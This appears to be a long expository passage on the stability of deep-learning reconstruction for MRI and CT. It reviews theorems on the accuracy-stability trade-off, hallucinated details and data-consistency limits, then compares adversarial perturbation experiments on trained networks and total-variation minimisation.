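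The same reasoning works for any classifier whose scores change slowly enough. Suppose the highest score leads every other score by at least g, and a perturbation of length ‖δ‖ reduces each lead by at most L‖δ‖. Then no perturbation shorter than g/L can change the label. For example, if the lead is 5 and L = 2, the label stays the same under every perturbation shorter than 2.5.

In *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI*, Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2021) prove that robust classifiers exist for a family of problems with well-separated data points. For each problem, some network correctly labels every data point and every input within a small distance of one. But they also prove that training may fail to find such a network. However small the permitted perturbation, there are problems for which every network of a size fixed in advance is either inaccurate or can be attacked on some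 of its data by changing at most two input values. Robust networks have to be larger for larger data sets.

This result has limited practical relevance, because the amount of data it requires grows with the product of the layers' widths, raised to the power 3/2. For ten hidden layers of 99 neurons each, that is 10³⁰ examples multiplied by an unspecified constant. The result does show that, for classifiers, training may not produce a stable network even when one exists. The argument for reconstruction likewise shows that a stable network exists, but not that training will produce one.

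### A stable template does not guarantee a stable network

The claim that networks inherit stability from classical algorithms applies best to unrolled networks, which imitate an iterative solver. Genzel and colleagues tested one such design, but also post-processing and fully learned networks, which do not.

Even an unrolled network keeps only part of the algorithm it is based on. The proof that total-variation (TV) minimisation is stable relies on its output having the lowest total variation among the images that fit the data. If a U-Net replaces the TV step, the output no longer has this property and the proof doesn't apply. The network still compares the image with the measurements, but this step can't correct errors in the kernel of the measurement operator.

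A more general argument for stable networks comes from approximation theory. Colbrook, Antun and Hansen (2022) explain in *The difficulty of computing stable and accurate neural networks* that neural networks can approximate any continuous function as closely as we like. So if a stable, continuous reconstruction map exists, a network can approximate it. But they also prove that for some problems, suitable networks exist but no algorithm can compute them, however much training data it has.

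In *On the barriers of AI and the trade-off between stability and accuracy*, Antun and Colbrook (2021) study problems closely related to TV minimisation. One is to minimise λ‖x‖₁ + ‖Ax − y‖₂, where ‖x‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of x. They give a pair of tiny matrices as a "very crude reason" for the difficulty. Suppose that a scanner takes one measurement of a two-pixel image, with A = [1, 1 + t] and y = 1, and we want the image with the smallest |x₁| + |x₂| that fits the measurement. If t is slightly above zero, brightness in the second pixel adds more to the measurement, so the answer is close to (0, 1). If t is slightly below zero, the answer is (1, 0).

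A computer can store the entries of A to only finitely many digits. An algorithm can request more digits, but it must eventually stop and return an answer. If the digits it has read are consistent with t = 0, the true t could still be positive or negative. The correct answers for these two cases are 1.4 apart, so whatever the algorithm returns is at least 0.7 away from one of them. Each exact matrix has a right answer and a network that gives it, but no algorithm can choose the right network for every matrix from finitely many digits.

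The full theorem turns this into a statement about accuracy. For any whole number K above 2, Colbrook and colleagues construct a class of problems that are well-conditioned by standard measures, with three properties:

- No algorithm can compute a network that is accurate to K digits, and no randomised algorithm can do so with a probability above 1/2.
- An algorithm can reach K − 1 digits, but there is no limit to how much training data it may need.
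- An algorithm can reach K − 2 digits from as little as one training example.

They also ran a small numerical test with 20 unknowns, 19 measurements and 8,000 training examples. For the class with K = 1, a learned version of a classical iterative solver had an error of 0.3, above the 0.1 needed for one correct digit. Storing the data to within 2⁻³⁰ instead of 2⁻¹⁰ made no difference. For the class with K = 6, the error was about 0.000003, above the 0.000001 needed for six digits.

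The theorem shows that there are problems where the error is in the sixth digit, which would be harmless in a medical image, and problems where it is in the first, which could be serious. It doesn't show that any real scanner poses either kind. The barrier also isn't specific to learning, since the networks that Colbrook and colleagues build by unrolling a classical solver missed the required accuracy in the same test. So the theorem shows that the existence of a stable network doesn't guarantee that training will find it, but it gives no special reason to expect an MRI network to do worse than TV minimisation.

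Standard training also gives reason to doubt that a continuous output protects a network, because it rewards accuracy on the training pairs and does not directly reward stability. Genzel and colleagues found that some networks they trained on noiseless data were unstable.

### The condition that makes the argument work

Whether any accurate method can be stable depends on the scanner and on the images that it has to tell apart. We can write the requirement as one inequality:

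‖x − x′‖ ≤ C‖A(x − x′)‖ for all images of interest x and x′

In words, two images that differ a lot must also have measurements that differ a lot. The constant C sets the minimum difference between the measurements for a given difference between the images.

If the inequality holds, two different images of interest can never have the same exact measurements, because the right-hand side would be zero. Each set of exact measurements therefore belongs to only one such image, and we can define an inverse map R by R(Ax) = x. Substituting this into the inequality gives

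‖R(y) − R(y′)‖ ≤ C‖y − y′‖

for any two sets of exact measurements y and y′. The inverse map is Lipschitz with constant C.

Real measurements contain an error e, so y = Ax + e may not match any image of interest exactly. We can then choose the image of interest x̂ whose measurements are closest to y. The true image x is also a candidate and misses y by ‖e‖, so x̂ misses it by no more than that. The measurements of x and x̂ therefore differ by at most 2‖e‖, and the inequality gives

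‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ 2C‖e‖

This bound holds for every error e, including one that an attacker chose with full knowledge of the method. It has the same form as Genzel and colleagues' bound for a robust method, in which the image error is at most a small constant times the noise level η.

This method can be discontinuous, because when two images fit y equally well, a tiny change in y can switch the output from one to the other. But both images lie within 2C‖e‖ of the truth, so they are at most 4C‖e‖ apart, and the jump is small when C and the noise are small. A reconstruction can therefore be robust without being continuous.

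The value of C depends on which images we care about. Suppose a scanner measures only the sum of two pixels. If the two pixels are always equal, a change of 1 in both has length √2 and changes the sum by 2, so C is about 0.7. If the second pixel is always −0.9 times the first, a change of (1, −0.9) has length 1.35 but changes the sum by only 0.1, so C is about 13.5. If every two-pixel image is possible, the change (1, −1) leaves the sum the same, so no value of C satisfies the condition. Gottschling and colleagues prove that when the condition fails, a method that reconstructs such images accurately cannot also be stable.

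The condition also limits where the theorem of Ohayon and colleagues applies. The theorem assumes that the measurements do not fully determine the image, but exact measurements do determine images that satisfy the inequality. The theorem applies again once there is noise.

### How sparsity can satisfy the condition

Classical theory gives a way to prove the inequality for sparse images. A vector is s-sparse if at most s of its entries are nonzero. Few medical images are sparse in their pixels, but most become nearly sparse after a wavelet transform, which describes an image as a sum of small patterns of different sizes and positions. From here on, x is the list of wavelet coefficients, and A includes the step that turns them back into an image.

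Antun and Colbrook state the robust null space property as follows. A matrix A has it, with order s and constants ρ between 0 and 1 and γ > 0, if

‖x_Ω‖₂ ≤ (ρ/√s)‖x_rest‖₁ + γ‖Ax‖₂

for every vector x and every choice Ω of at most s positions. Here x_Ω keeps the entries at those positions and x_rest keeps all the others.

For a vector in the kernel, the last term is zero, so the inequality means that the vector can't have most of its size in a few entries. For example, if the kernel consists of multiples of (1, −1), the property fails even for s = 1, because 1 is more than ρ × 1. The measurements indeed can't distinguish the sparse vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) in this case. If the kernel consists of multiples of (1, −1, 1, −1), a single entry has size 1 and the rest add up to 3, so the property holds for s = 1 with ρ = 1/2, and any two different 1-sparse vectors have different measurements.

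The stability condition follows in a few steps. Take two s-sparse vectors and let d be their difference, which has at most 2s nonzero entries. Call the s largest entries d_top and the remaining ones d_low. Since d_low has at most s nonzero entries, ‖d_low‖₁ is at most √s‖d_low‖₂, so the property gives

‖d_top‖₂ ≤ ρ‖d_low‖₂ + γ‖Ad‖₂

But d_low is no larger than d_top, so we can replace it by d_top on the right and rearrange to get ‖d_top‖₂ ≤ γ‖Ad‖₂/(1 − ρ). The whole of d is at most √2 times as long as d_top, and therefore

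‖d‖₂ ≤ √2γ/(1 − ρ) × ‖Ad‖₂

With ρ = 1/2 and γ = √2, this is the stability condition with C = 4. Antun and Colbrook give a looser constant, (3ρ + 5)γ/(2(1 − ρ)), which equals about 9.2 for the same values.

The property also gives a guarantee for a method that we can run. Suppose that x̂ minimises λ‖z‖₁ + ‖Az − y‖₂ over all z, where λ is at most C₁/(C₂√s). Antun and Colbrook state that

‖x̂ − x‖₂ ≤ 2C₁σ_s(x)/√s + (C₁/(λ√s) + C₂)‖e‖₂

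where σ_s(x) measures how far x is from being s-sparse, and C₁ and C₂ depend only on ρ and γ. The first term is the price of an imperfect assumption about the image, and the second is the effect of the perturbation. With the largest permitted λ and the same values of ρ and γ, the multiplier on ‖e‖₂ is about 37. If the image and its measurements have similar lengths, a 1% perturbation could then cause an error of up to 37%. This is a limit on the worst case, and typical errors may be much smaller, but a proof of robustness can still permit a good deal of damage.

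TV minimisation needs a separate proof because it assumes that the differences between neighbouring pixels are sparse, and small errors in these differences can add up across an image. *Stable image reconstruction using total variation minimization* (Needell and Ward, 2012) describes a case in which a single wrong difference of size α shifts every pixel by α. In a 256 by 256 image, the resulting error would have a Euclidean norm of 256α.

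They prove that the kernel of a suitable measurement matrix prevents this. For an image of N pixels, the error of TV minimisation is at most a constant times

log(N/s) × (distance of the differences from s-sparse/√s + noise level)

The scanner needs a number of measurements proportional to s log(N/s). For N = 65,536 and s = 1,000, the logarithm is about 4.2, so the guarantee is only slightly weaker than the one for sparse vectors. But Needell and Ward prove it for measurements designed for the purpose, and a hospital scanner may not take such measurements.

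### Whether real scanners qualify

Antun and Colbrook describe a check called the flip test. They reverse the order of an image's wavelet coefficients, simulate the scan, reconstruct the coefficients and put them back in their original order. The robust null space property does not depend on the coefficients' positions, so if it explained why reconstruction works, the reversal would make no difference. Because the reversal made the results clearly worse, they conclude that the usual matrices for MRI and tomography lack the property at any useful sparsity level.

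The theory still applies because real images are sparse in a more specific way. Their large coefficients belong mostly to the coarse patterns, which depend on the centre of k-space, where scanners usually collect more data. Colbrook and colleagues therefore limit the number of nonzero coefficients at each scale separately, and use a version of the null space property adapted to these limits. This property again implies ‖x − x′‖ ≤ C‖A(x − x′)‖ for images within the limits.

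They prove that a suitable random choice of k-space readings has this property with high probability, with ρ = 1/2 and γ = √2. In this setting, an algorithm can also compute the stable network, so the barrier to computing networks does not apply. With n layers, the network's error is at most a constant times δ + e⁻ⁿ, where δ covers the noise and the image's distance from the sparse class.

These assumptions are narrower than clinical practice. Genzel and colleagues mention that the standard fastMRI benchmark of knee scans omits whole lines of k-space instead of scattered readings. Learned methods also aim to do better than sparsity by using whatever the training images have in common, and nobody can exactly define the set of images that share those features. A single pair of realistic images from that set with nearly equal measurements can disprove the condition for a given C, but failing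 to find such a pair does not prove it.

The argument of Genzel, Macdonald and März therefore supports the claim that robust reconstruction is possible where the inequality holds with a modest C, and that a network may achieve it with suitable training. A continuous output alone doesn't establish this. Classifiers similarly need images with different labels to be far enough apart. For everyday photographs, human vision is good evidence that they are, since people still recognise a cat after a small perturbation. No one can look at undersampled k-space and confirm in the same way that it contains enough information to show a lesion.

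## Images that measurements can barely tell apart

When the stability condition fails, some images that look very different produce nearly the same measurements. These pairs cause a kind of instability that photograph classifiers do not have, because the data may contain almost nothing to distinguish the two images even before an attack.

Gottschling and colleagues built their theory of unstable reconstruction on these pairs. In the title of their 2020 version, they called deep learning for such problems "typically unstable". In the final version, published in *SIAM Review* in 2025, they argue more generally that any reconstruction method, learned or not, can hallucinate or become unstable if it is too accurate on certain images.

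### Two images are enough

Suppose that a reconstruction map Ψ recovers two images, x and x′, from their exact measurements to within a small number η. Suppose also that the two sets of measurements differ by at most η:

‖Ψ(Ax) − x‖ < η, ‖Ψ(Ax′) − x′‖ < η and ‖A(x − x′)‖ ≤ η

The direct distance from x to x′ can't be longer than a route through the two reconstructions, so

‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖x − Ψ(Ax)‖ + ‖Ψ(Ax) − Ψ(Ax′)‖ + ‖Ψ(Ax′) − x′‖

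The two reconstruction errors on the right are each below η. The reconstructions themselves must therefore be more than ‖x − x′‖ − 2η apart, although their inputs are at most η apart. If x and x′ are more than 2η apart, the slope of Ψ between the two inputs is greater than

(‖x − x′‖ − 2η)/η

For two images a fixed distance apart, this bound grows without limit as η shrinks. Gottschling and colleagues also show that if Ψ is continuous, the bound holds at every input in some small ball around Ax, so the instability is not confined to a single set of measurements.

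The derivation uses nothing specific to neural networks. It holds even if the kernel of A contains only the zero image, as long as A greatly shrinks the difference between the two images. This can happen in multi-coil MRI because the operator is ill-conditioned.

The 2020 version includes a small numerical example. The "image" is a one-dimensional signal of 512 values, and the simulated scanner records 77 of its Fourier coefficients, mostly at low frequencies. A "tumour" z consists of a narrow, rapidly varying pattern. It has length 0.4, but it changes the measurements by only 0.005566, because most of its content lies at frequencies that the scanner skips. Gottschling and colleagues trained a U-Net on 75 random piecewise-smooth signals and on copies of six of them with the tumour added. If a network recovers a signal with and without the tumour to within η = 0.005566, its slope must exceed

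(0.4 − 2 × 0.005566)/0.005566 ≈ 70

In their experiment, a small perturbation made the tumour appear in the reconstruction of a signal without it, and another made it disappear from the reconstruction of a signal that contained it. A classical sparse method based on wavelets avoided the false tumour, but it also failed to show the tumour when it was present.

A slope of 70 does not prove that the network is less stable than a classical method. The 2020 version also gives a guarantee for sparse reconstruction from suitably sampled and scaled Fourier data. For signals of 512 values, this guarantee allows a Lipschitz constant of up to about 120, though the actual constant may be far lower.

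Adding A(x′ − x) to the data from x turns the reconstruction of x into that of x′. A real tumour would cause the same change in the data. As with the lesion earlier, showing the tumour is a false alarm only if noise or a fault could have produced that change in a healthy patient's data. In the example, the change averages about 0.0006 per reading. Whether the network's steepness is a defect therefore depends on the scanner's noise, which the bound does not include.

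### What stability costs in accuracy

We can also read the derivation in the other direction. If the Lipschitz constant of Ψ is at most L, the two reconstructions can't be more than L‖A(x − x′)‖ apart, and therefore

error on x + error on x′ ≥ ‖x − x′‖ − L‖A(x − x′)‖

At least one of the two errors must be half of the right-hand side or more. The table applies this to the tumour example.

| Lipschitz constant of the map | Lowest possible error on the worse of the two signals |
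|---|---|
| 1 | 0.197 |
| 10 | 0.172 |
| 50 | 0.061 |
| 72 or more | No lower limit |

This is the accuracy-stability trade-off. A map with a Lipschitz constant of 10 must have an error of at least 0.172, or 43% of the tumour's size, on at least one of the two signals. No architecture or training method can improve on these figures, because they depend only on the two signals and on A. But a badly trained network can do worse and be both inaccurate and unstable.

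Gottschling and colleagues also consider a network that recovers x well but returns a very different image, x″, for a neighbour of x. They suggest that this "inconsistent performance" can occur when x is in the training set and its neighbour is not. The same steps give a slope of at least (‖x − x″‖ − 2η)/η.

More training data does not remove the trade-off, because a new image can differ from an existing one yet have nearly the same measurements. For certain Fourier sampling problems, Gottschling and colleagues prove that adding two training images is enough to make any network that fits the data unstable, even if both are arbitrarily close to images already in the set. In another theorem, they construct sets of images for which a sufficiently accurate map has at most 1/p of the worst-case error of a sparse method, but a slope of at least p. For example, reducing the error to a hundredth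 of the sparse method's requires a slope of at least 100. They chose these sets to produce the effect, so the theorems do not establish how steep a network for real brain scans must be.

Gottschling and colleagues showed the trade-off in trained networks with an experiment modelled on one by Genzel and colleagues. They trained the same unrolled network three times on 25,000 images of ellipses, using about 17% of k-space, with noiseless, slightly noisy and very noisy measurements in turn. They then attacked each version on ten images. The version trained without noise was the most accurate on clean data and the least stable, while the version trained with the most noise was the least accurate and the most stable. They also wrote the word "SIAM" into a test image. Although the training images contained no text, the two versions trained with little or no noise reproduced the word accurately,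 but the most stable version did not.

### A stable map can still hallucinate

A network can avoid steepness by getting one of the two images wrong. Suppose that z is a detail, such as a tumour, with ‖Az‖ ≤ δ, and that Ψ recovers the image x + z to within δ. Let the Lipschitz constant of Ψ be at most L. A healthy patient with the image x now has a scan with noise e, where ‖e‖ ≤ δ. The scanner records Ax + e, which differs from A(x + z) by at most ‖e‖ + ‖Az‖ ≤ 2δ. The output can then differ from Ψ(A(x + z)) by at most 2Lδ, and adding the original error of δ gives

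‖Ψ(Ax + e) − (x + z)‖ ≤ (1 + 2L)δ

With the tumour's numbers and L = 1, the right-hand side is about 0.017. The healthy patient's reconstruction therefore lies within 0.017 of an image with a tumour and at least 0.38 from the truth. Gottschling and colleagues call this detail transfer. Stability causes the error here, because a map with a small Lipschitz constant must send similar measurements to similar images. By the same argument with the two images swapped, a stable map that recovers the healthy image will erase the tumour.

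Even a perfectly stable network can hallucinate. A network whose last layer has only zero weights can return the same image, x + z, for every input. Its Lipschitz constant is then 0, but it shows the tumour in every patient. Gottschling and colleagues use this network to prove that every common architecture can hallucinate in this way.

To produce detail transfer in a trained network, they added small pictures of a thumb and Mickey Mouse's head to a brain image from the fastMRI collection. They designed the Mickey Mouse shape to lie in the kernel of an operator that keeps 20% of k-space, whereas the thumb clearly affected the measurements. They then trained a U-Net to reconstruct this image and 1,200 ordinary brain images. When they tested it on the same brain image without Mickey Mouse, its reconstruction still contained Mickey Mouse, but the thumb appeared only when it was in the test image.

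Part of this result was certain in advance. Mickey Mouse lies in the kernel, so the brain with the thumb has exactly the same measurements with or without Mickey Mouse, and any network without a random component must return the same image for both. The experiment also showed that ordinary training made the network learn the strange image, one of 1,201, and that Mickey Mouse appeared even when the thumb was missing and the measurements were therefore different.

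A CT version of the experiment used a detail that was close to the kernel but not in it. Gottschling and colleagues simulated scans from 50 angles and included one image with the word "SIAM" among 95 real CT images in the last stage of training. The network later added the word when it reconstructed the clean version of that image. In both experiments, the researchers used their knowledge of A to design the detail and tested the network on the same image they had added it to. The experiments show that the mechanism works in trained networks, but not how often a real lesion is so nearly invisible to the scanner.

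The same caution applies to a theorem about hallucinations that occur "with high probability". If a Lipschitz continuous map is accurate on a finite set of images, and a detail is nearly invisible in the measurements, then the set can be enlarged so that the map gets this detail wrong for almost every new image. The proof does this by adding many variants of the detail to one training image. The map reconstructs all of the resulting images as the original image without the detail. Good performance on training and test images is therefore an unreliable guarantee, since the finite set could include both. However, the theorem does not imply that hallucinations are likely for the patients whom a hospital actually scans.

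These theorems largely don't apply to classical sparse methods when the stability condition holds for sparse images, because two sparse images with nearly equal measurements must be nearly equal. If the healthy image is not sparse, the method may still reconstruct it incorrectly. Gottschling and colleagues would not call this a hallucination, since nobody could have expected an accurate reconstruction. That distinction is partly a matter of definition, and it makes little difference to a patient with a false finding. They make a stronger practical argument that the errors of such methods tend to look like wavelet patterns, which are easier to recognise as artefacts than a well-formed false structure.

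### How large a false detail can be

*On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up paper, uses these pairs to derive limits on hallucinations. It starts with the feasible set of a scan, which contains every image of interest that could have produced the measurements y with noise below a limit ε. The diameter of this set is the largest distance between any two images in it.

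In the tumour example, measurements halfway between those of the two signals lie about 0.0028 from each. If the noise can be slightly larger than this, both signals are in the feasible set, so its diameter is at least 0.4. Any output is then at least 0.2 from one of them. But if a method always returns an image from the feasible set, its error can't exceed the set's diameter, because the true image is also in the set.

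Iagaru and colleagues define the worst-case kernel size as the largest diameter of the feasible set over all possible measurements. A method whose outputs are always realistic and agree with the data cannot transfer a detail larger than this. They also prove that any method that is too stable will transfer details that are small relative to the diameter of the feasible set. The same happens if a method agrees with the data but its possible outputs for one scan are too similar. These results also cover nonlinear scanner models if the models are continuous and the noise is additive.

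The upper limit depends on both requirements. Agreement with the data alone sets no limit, because it does not constrain the kernel part of the image. It also does not prevent steepness, since a map that recovers both x and x′ perfectly agrees with the data in both cases. *Data-Consistent Learning of Inverse Problems* (2026) accordingly describes hallucinations that agree with the data as to some extent unavoidable.

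The diameter depends on the scanner and on the images of interest, so one can estimate it before choosing a network. Iagaru and colleagues do this with a sample of images and apply the method to accelerated MRI and satellite photographs. They prove that the estimate converges to the true diameter under suitable assumptions about the sample. With a limited sample, the estimate may be too low, because the sample may lack the pair of images that differ most while producing nearly the same measurements. For example, it may include no images with a rare tumour.

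### A decision boundary inside a regression

The bounds so far treat noise as something with a maximum size. A constructed example with random noise shows what happens to the best possible reconstruction. Suppose that a patient's image is either x or x + z, with equal probability, and that each real number the scanner records has independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Let t be the distance that the measurements have moved from Ax in the direction of Az, so that t = 0 for the exact data of the healthy patient and t = ‖Az‖ for those of the patient with the tumour. Bayes' rule gives the probability that the tumour is present:

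p = 1/(1 + exp(−‖Az‖(t − ‖Az‖/2)/σ²))

The estimate with the lowest expected squared error is the probability-weighted average of the two images, x + pz. It equals x when the tumour is certainly absent, equals x + z when it is certainly present, and otherwise shows a fainter tumour.

The formula for p is a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. It is steepest at the halfway point, where its slope is ‖Az‖/(4σ²). Since the image moves by ‖z‖ as p goes from 0 to 1, the greatest slope of the reconstruction is

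‖z‖‖Az‖/(4σ²)

With the tumour's numbers and σ = 0.01, the greatest slope is only about 5.6. The noise hides the tumour so well that p is 0.46 for the healthy patient's exact data and 0.54 for the exact data of the patient with the tumour. Both patients get an image with a tumour at about half strength. With σ = 0.001, the reconstruction is nearly always right. The greatest slope is then about 557, and p rises from 0.1 to 0.9 within a seventh of the distance between the two sets of exact data.

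As σ approaches zero, the curve becomes a step. The reconstruction is x on one side of the halfway point and x + z on the other. The points where it changes form a decision boundary, as in a classifier, even though the output is an image. The margin is half of ‖Az‖, or about 0.0028.

An attacker can exploit this boundary just as in a classifier. With σ = 0.001, the noise in 77 complex readings, or 154 real numbers, typically has a length of 0.001 × √154 ≈ 0.012. A perturbation less than a quarter as long can bring a healthy patient's exact data to the boundary if it points in the direction of Az. Random noise rarely has a large enough component in that direction, so it crosses the boundary in only about one scan in 370. The steepness is not a result of poor training, because this is the best possible estimate for the problem and a flatter map would have a larger average error.

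The example also shows why the greatest slope can be a misleading measure of danger. As with a classifier, the danger depends on the margin, which is the distance from the exact data to the boundary. If the tumour changed the measurements by 0.04 instead of 0.005566, the greatest slope at σ = 0.001 would rise from 557 to 4,000. But the margin would also grow, to 0.02, so an attacker would need a perturbation about seven times as large to reach the boundary.

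The step appears because only two images are possible. Suppose instead that the image is x + cz, where the strength c varies continuously and follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The best estimate then changes at a constant rate,

‖z‖‖Az‖/(‖Az‖² + σ²)

which is about 70 for σ = 0.001 and never exceeds ‖z‖/‖Az‖, or about 72, however small σ becomes. This reconstruction is still steep, but it has no boundary. So the argument that a continuous output helps is right for features that can have any strength. It is weaker for features that are either present or absent, such as an extra blood vessel, because a half-strength version is not a plausible image.

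### Realism and randomness

In the two-image example with σ = 0.01, showing the tumour at half strength keeps the slope low, but the resulting image matches neither possible patient. If we require a realistic image, a deterministic map must return either x or x + z. If it shows the tumour for some measurements and not for others, its output must jump by 0.4 somewhere between them, even though the noise is too strong to justify a confident choice.

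This is a simple case of the result by Ohayon and colleagues that deterministic reconstructions become more sensitive to small changes in the measurements as they get more realistic and more consistent with the data. Their condition concerns pairs of reconstructions and measurements, so near the halfway point, where about half of the patients have the tumour, the map would have to show it for about half of the measurements.

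They point out that only a method with a random component can meet the condition exactly, and that it must be a posterior sampler, which draws each image with its probability given the measurements. In the example, a sampler would show the tumour with probability p. Changing the data from the healthy patient's to the tumour patient's would raise this probability only from 0.46 to 0.54, so there is no jump.

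Although this sampler's randomness makes the probabilities stable, it doesn't add the missing measurements, so a single image would be little better than a coin toss. It would show a complete, realistic tumour in 46% of the scans that gave the healthy patient's exact data. A doctor would need to see many samples to notice the uncertainty, and averaging them would produce the half-strength tumour again.

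Many networks that aim for realism have no effective random component. Ohayon and colleagues discuss conditional generative adversarial networks, in which one network restores images while another tries to tell the results from real ones. In theory, the best restorer of this kind is random, but trained restorers often ignore the random numbers in their input, and many developers leave them out. The steepness result then applies to these restorers. Ohayon and colleagues also make use of the steepness by slightly varying the input to such a network, which can produce a range of plausible images, much as a random method would.

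### Whether the training pairs show the right answer

Gottschling and colleagues argue that classifiers and reconstruction networks also differ in their training data. In classification, each training example pairs an input with its correct label, so the examples are samples of the function the network should learn. In reconstruction, the examples are pairs of measurements and true images, (Ax, x). An optimal map, which they define as one with the smallest possible worst-case error over all images of interest, may not pass through these pairs. They call this a paradox in the 2020 version.

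Their proof uses two images, x and x + z, where z has length 1/2 and lies in the kernel of A. Both images have the same measurements, so any deterministic map must return the same output for both. The output with the smallest worst-case error is the midpoint, x + z/2, which is 1/4 from each image. If the training set contains only x and a network learns to recover it to within 0.01, the network's error on x + z is at least 0.49, almost twice the optimal worst-case error. If the training set contains both images, no network can fit both closely. Neither training set contains the midpoint.

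In the later version, Gottschling and colleagues keep the contrast but describe its cause more carefully, now including ill-conditioned operators as well. They add that if A is well-conditioned and its kernel contains only zero, the training pairs do lie on an optimal map with a small Lipschitz constant. The same is true of exact measurements whenever the stability condition holds, since each set of measurements then corresponds to only one image of interest.

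The contrast therefore concerns whether the input determines the answer, which is not quite the same as whether the output is a label or an image. A classifier can face the same difficulty, for example if it is trained to predict biopsy results from blurry scans. Two patients could have practically identical scans and different results, so the labels would not be samples of a single correct function either. Gottschling and colleagues avoid this case by assuming that a labelling function exists.

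A network can also learn the optimal map from training pairs that don't lie on it. Training on squared error favours the average of the two images, weighted by how often each occurs. This average is the midpoint if they are equally common. But if only 1% of the training examples with these measurements contain the tumour z, it is x + 0.01z, with an error of 0.005 for a patient without the tumour and 0.495 for a patient with it.

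## What experiments on trained networks found

The bounds in the last section hold for every reconstruction map but don't show how sensitive a particular trained network is. Researchers have tried to measure this by attacking networks, and since 2020 they have reached conflicting conclusions.

### Early reports of instability

According to Genzel and colleagues, Huang and colleagues made the first attempt to extend adversarial attacks from classifiers to reconstruction networks, in 2018. They showed that a distorted input could make a network lose small features in limited-angle CT, where the scanner views the body from only part of the usual range of directions. This is weak evidence of a flaw specific to networks, because no method can robustly recover every edge from such a scan. CT captures an edge sharply only if some of its beams run along that edge, and a limited range of directions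 leaves some edges without such beams.

Antun, Renna and colleagues (2020) tested six networks, four for MRI and two for CT, in *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction*. They started from much the same contrast with classifiers as Genzel and colleagues, and called it paradoxical that deep learning produces unstable methods where stable ones exist.

Their attack searches for a change r to the image that maximises

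½‖f(y + Ar) − f(y)‖² − (λ/2)‖r‖²

where f is the network and y the unperturbed measurements. The second term discourages large perturbations but sets no fixed limit, so the size of r depends on λ and on how long the search runs. An earlier version of the work, which Antun, Renna and colleagues (2019) released under the same main title, lists 2,000 to 6,000 steps for one network and only 12 to 24 for another.

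The smallest perturbation used on Deep MRI, a network trained on heart scans, was invisible in the image but produced artefacts that a doctor could mistake for anatomy. The largest produced a distortion that a doctor would reject at once. AUTOMAP's output came to look like an ordinary noisy scan, and a small heart symbol that Antun and colleagues had drawn on a brain image gradually vanished in the noise. They gave the same perturbed data to classical methods based on sparsity, which showed no such damage, but they never searched for perturbations that would harm those methods.

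They also added playing-card symbols and the words "CAN U SEE IT" to the images to test whether the networks would keep unfamiliar details. A CT network trained only on ellipses erased them all, and an MRI network called DAGAN blurred them badly. Deep MRI, which was very fragile under attack, reproduced them clearly, although its training images contained no letters or symbols. Networks that did very well on either the attack test or the detail test tended to do very badly on the other. We would expect this from the accuracy-stability trade-off, but six networks are too few to establish a pattern.

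Another test gave the networks more data than they had trained on. The ellipse network had trained on 50 views, and the researchers tested it on between 33 and 500 views taken from simulated scans of 1,000. Its accuracy fell steeply as the number of views grew. The other CT network and DAGAN also got worse, a fourth network stopped improving, and only Deep MRI benefited from the extra data. AUTOMAP accepts just one input size, so they could not test it. The extra data probably failed to help most of the networks because they had learned to remove the streaks or overlaps of one sampling pattern, and more data produces different ones. This matters because some scanners let the operator choose how much to undersample each scan.

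Antun and colleagues also argued that harmful perturbations are "not necessarily rare events". They took the smallest Deep MRI perturbation and added random noise a quarter as long, and the artefact remained. This suggests that a ball of harmful perturbations surrounds the one they found, which would give random noise a nonzero chance of landing in it. However, that chance may be negligible. Noise can land in such a ball only if it points within about 14 degrees of the centre, and in 100 dimensions fewer than one random direction in 10⁵⁹ does. K-space data have thousands of dimensions, which makes the fraction smaller still. The full set of harmful perturbations is probably much larger than the ball, so this calculation doesn't estimate the real risk, and neither does the experiment. Antun and colleagues expected the probability to be hard to estimate, since patient movement and equipment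 faults add to the random noise.

### Attacking total-variation minimisation as well

Genzel and colleagues thought a fair test had to attack a classical method too. They trained more than 25 networks, including post-processing, fully learned and unrolled designs, and added random noise to the training measurements (jittering). The test problems included short one-dimensional signals and handwritten digits, both measured with random Gaussian matrices, as well as simulated ellipses and real knee images from fastMRI. For the ellipses, they simulated either an MRI scan with 40 radial lines through k-space or a CT scan with 60 views. For the knees, they used 50 radial lines, which cover about 17% of k-space.

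TV minimisation has no explicit formula to differentiate, so Genzel and colleagues treated the steps of its iterative solver as network layers and backpropagated through them. They also retuned TV minimisation for different noise levels, an advantage the networks did not have. The table gives the average relative errors for the MRI versions of the ellipse and knee problems at the largest perturbations.

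| Images and perturbation size | Method | No perturbation | Worst perturbation found | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ellipses, 8% | TV minimisation | 0.4% | 20.7% | 5.5% |
| Ellipses, 8% | U-Net | 2.9% | 20.4% | 3.7% |
| Ellipses, 8% | Unrolled network | 1.5% | 19.0% | 2.5% |
| Knees, 2.5% | TV minimisation | 8.4% | 13.0% | 8.7% |
| Knees, 2.5% | U-Net | 8.2% | 9.8% | 8.3% |
| Knees, 2.5% | Unrolled network | 7.1% | 9.2% | 7.2% |

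On the knee images, the attack raised the error of TV minimisation by 4.6 percentage points and that of the U-Net by 1.7. The difference was larger for handwritten digits, which suit TV minimisation poorly. With a perturbation of 10%, the error of TV minimisation rose from 15% to 51%, while that of the unrolled network rose from 2.5% to 18%. The methods were close on the ellipses, which suit TV minimisation well. TV minimisation was the most accurate without noise and slightly ahead of the unrolled network at 0.5%, but the unrolled network was ahead from 1% upwards. Genzel and colleagues concluded that, in every scenario, they could find networks that were at least as robust as TV minimisation.

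They also describe the gap between chosen and random perturbations as comparable for all methods. That is fair if we measure the gap as the difference between the two errors, which is 15 to 17 percentage points for each method on the ellipses. But relative to the effect of random noise, the gap is wider for the networks. The chosen perturbation raised the error of TV minimisation about 4 times as much as random noise did, and that of the unrolled network about 17 times as much. This is because random noise hardly affects the network, so a test with random noise reveals less about its worst case.

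Under attack, TV minimisation lost fine detail and produced flat patches and isolated bright points. The networks' images stayed sharp, but under the largest perturbations they contained false structures, such as extra ellipses or, in the knee images, tiny vessels in the outer layer of fat. The centre of the knee, which matters most for diagnosis, was largely unaffected.

### Where the false ellipses came from

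In the transfer test described earlier, TV minimisation produced the same false ellipses from measurements with an 8% perturbation designed for the unrolled network, which showed that the networks were not the source of the ellipses.

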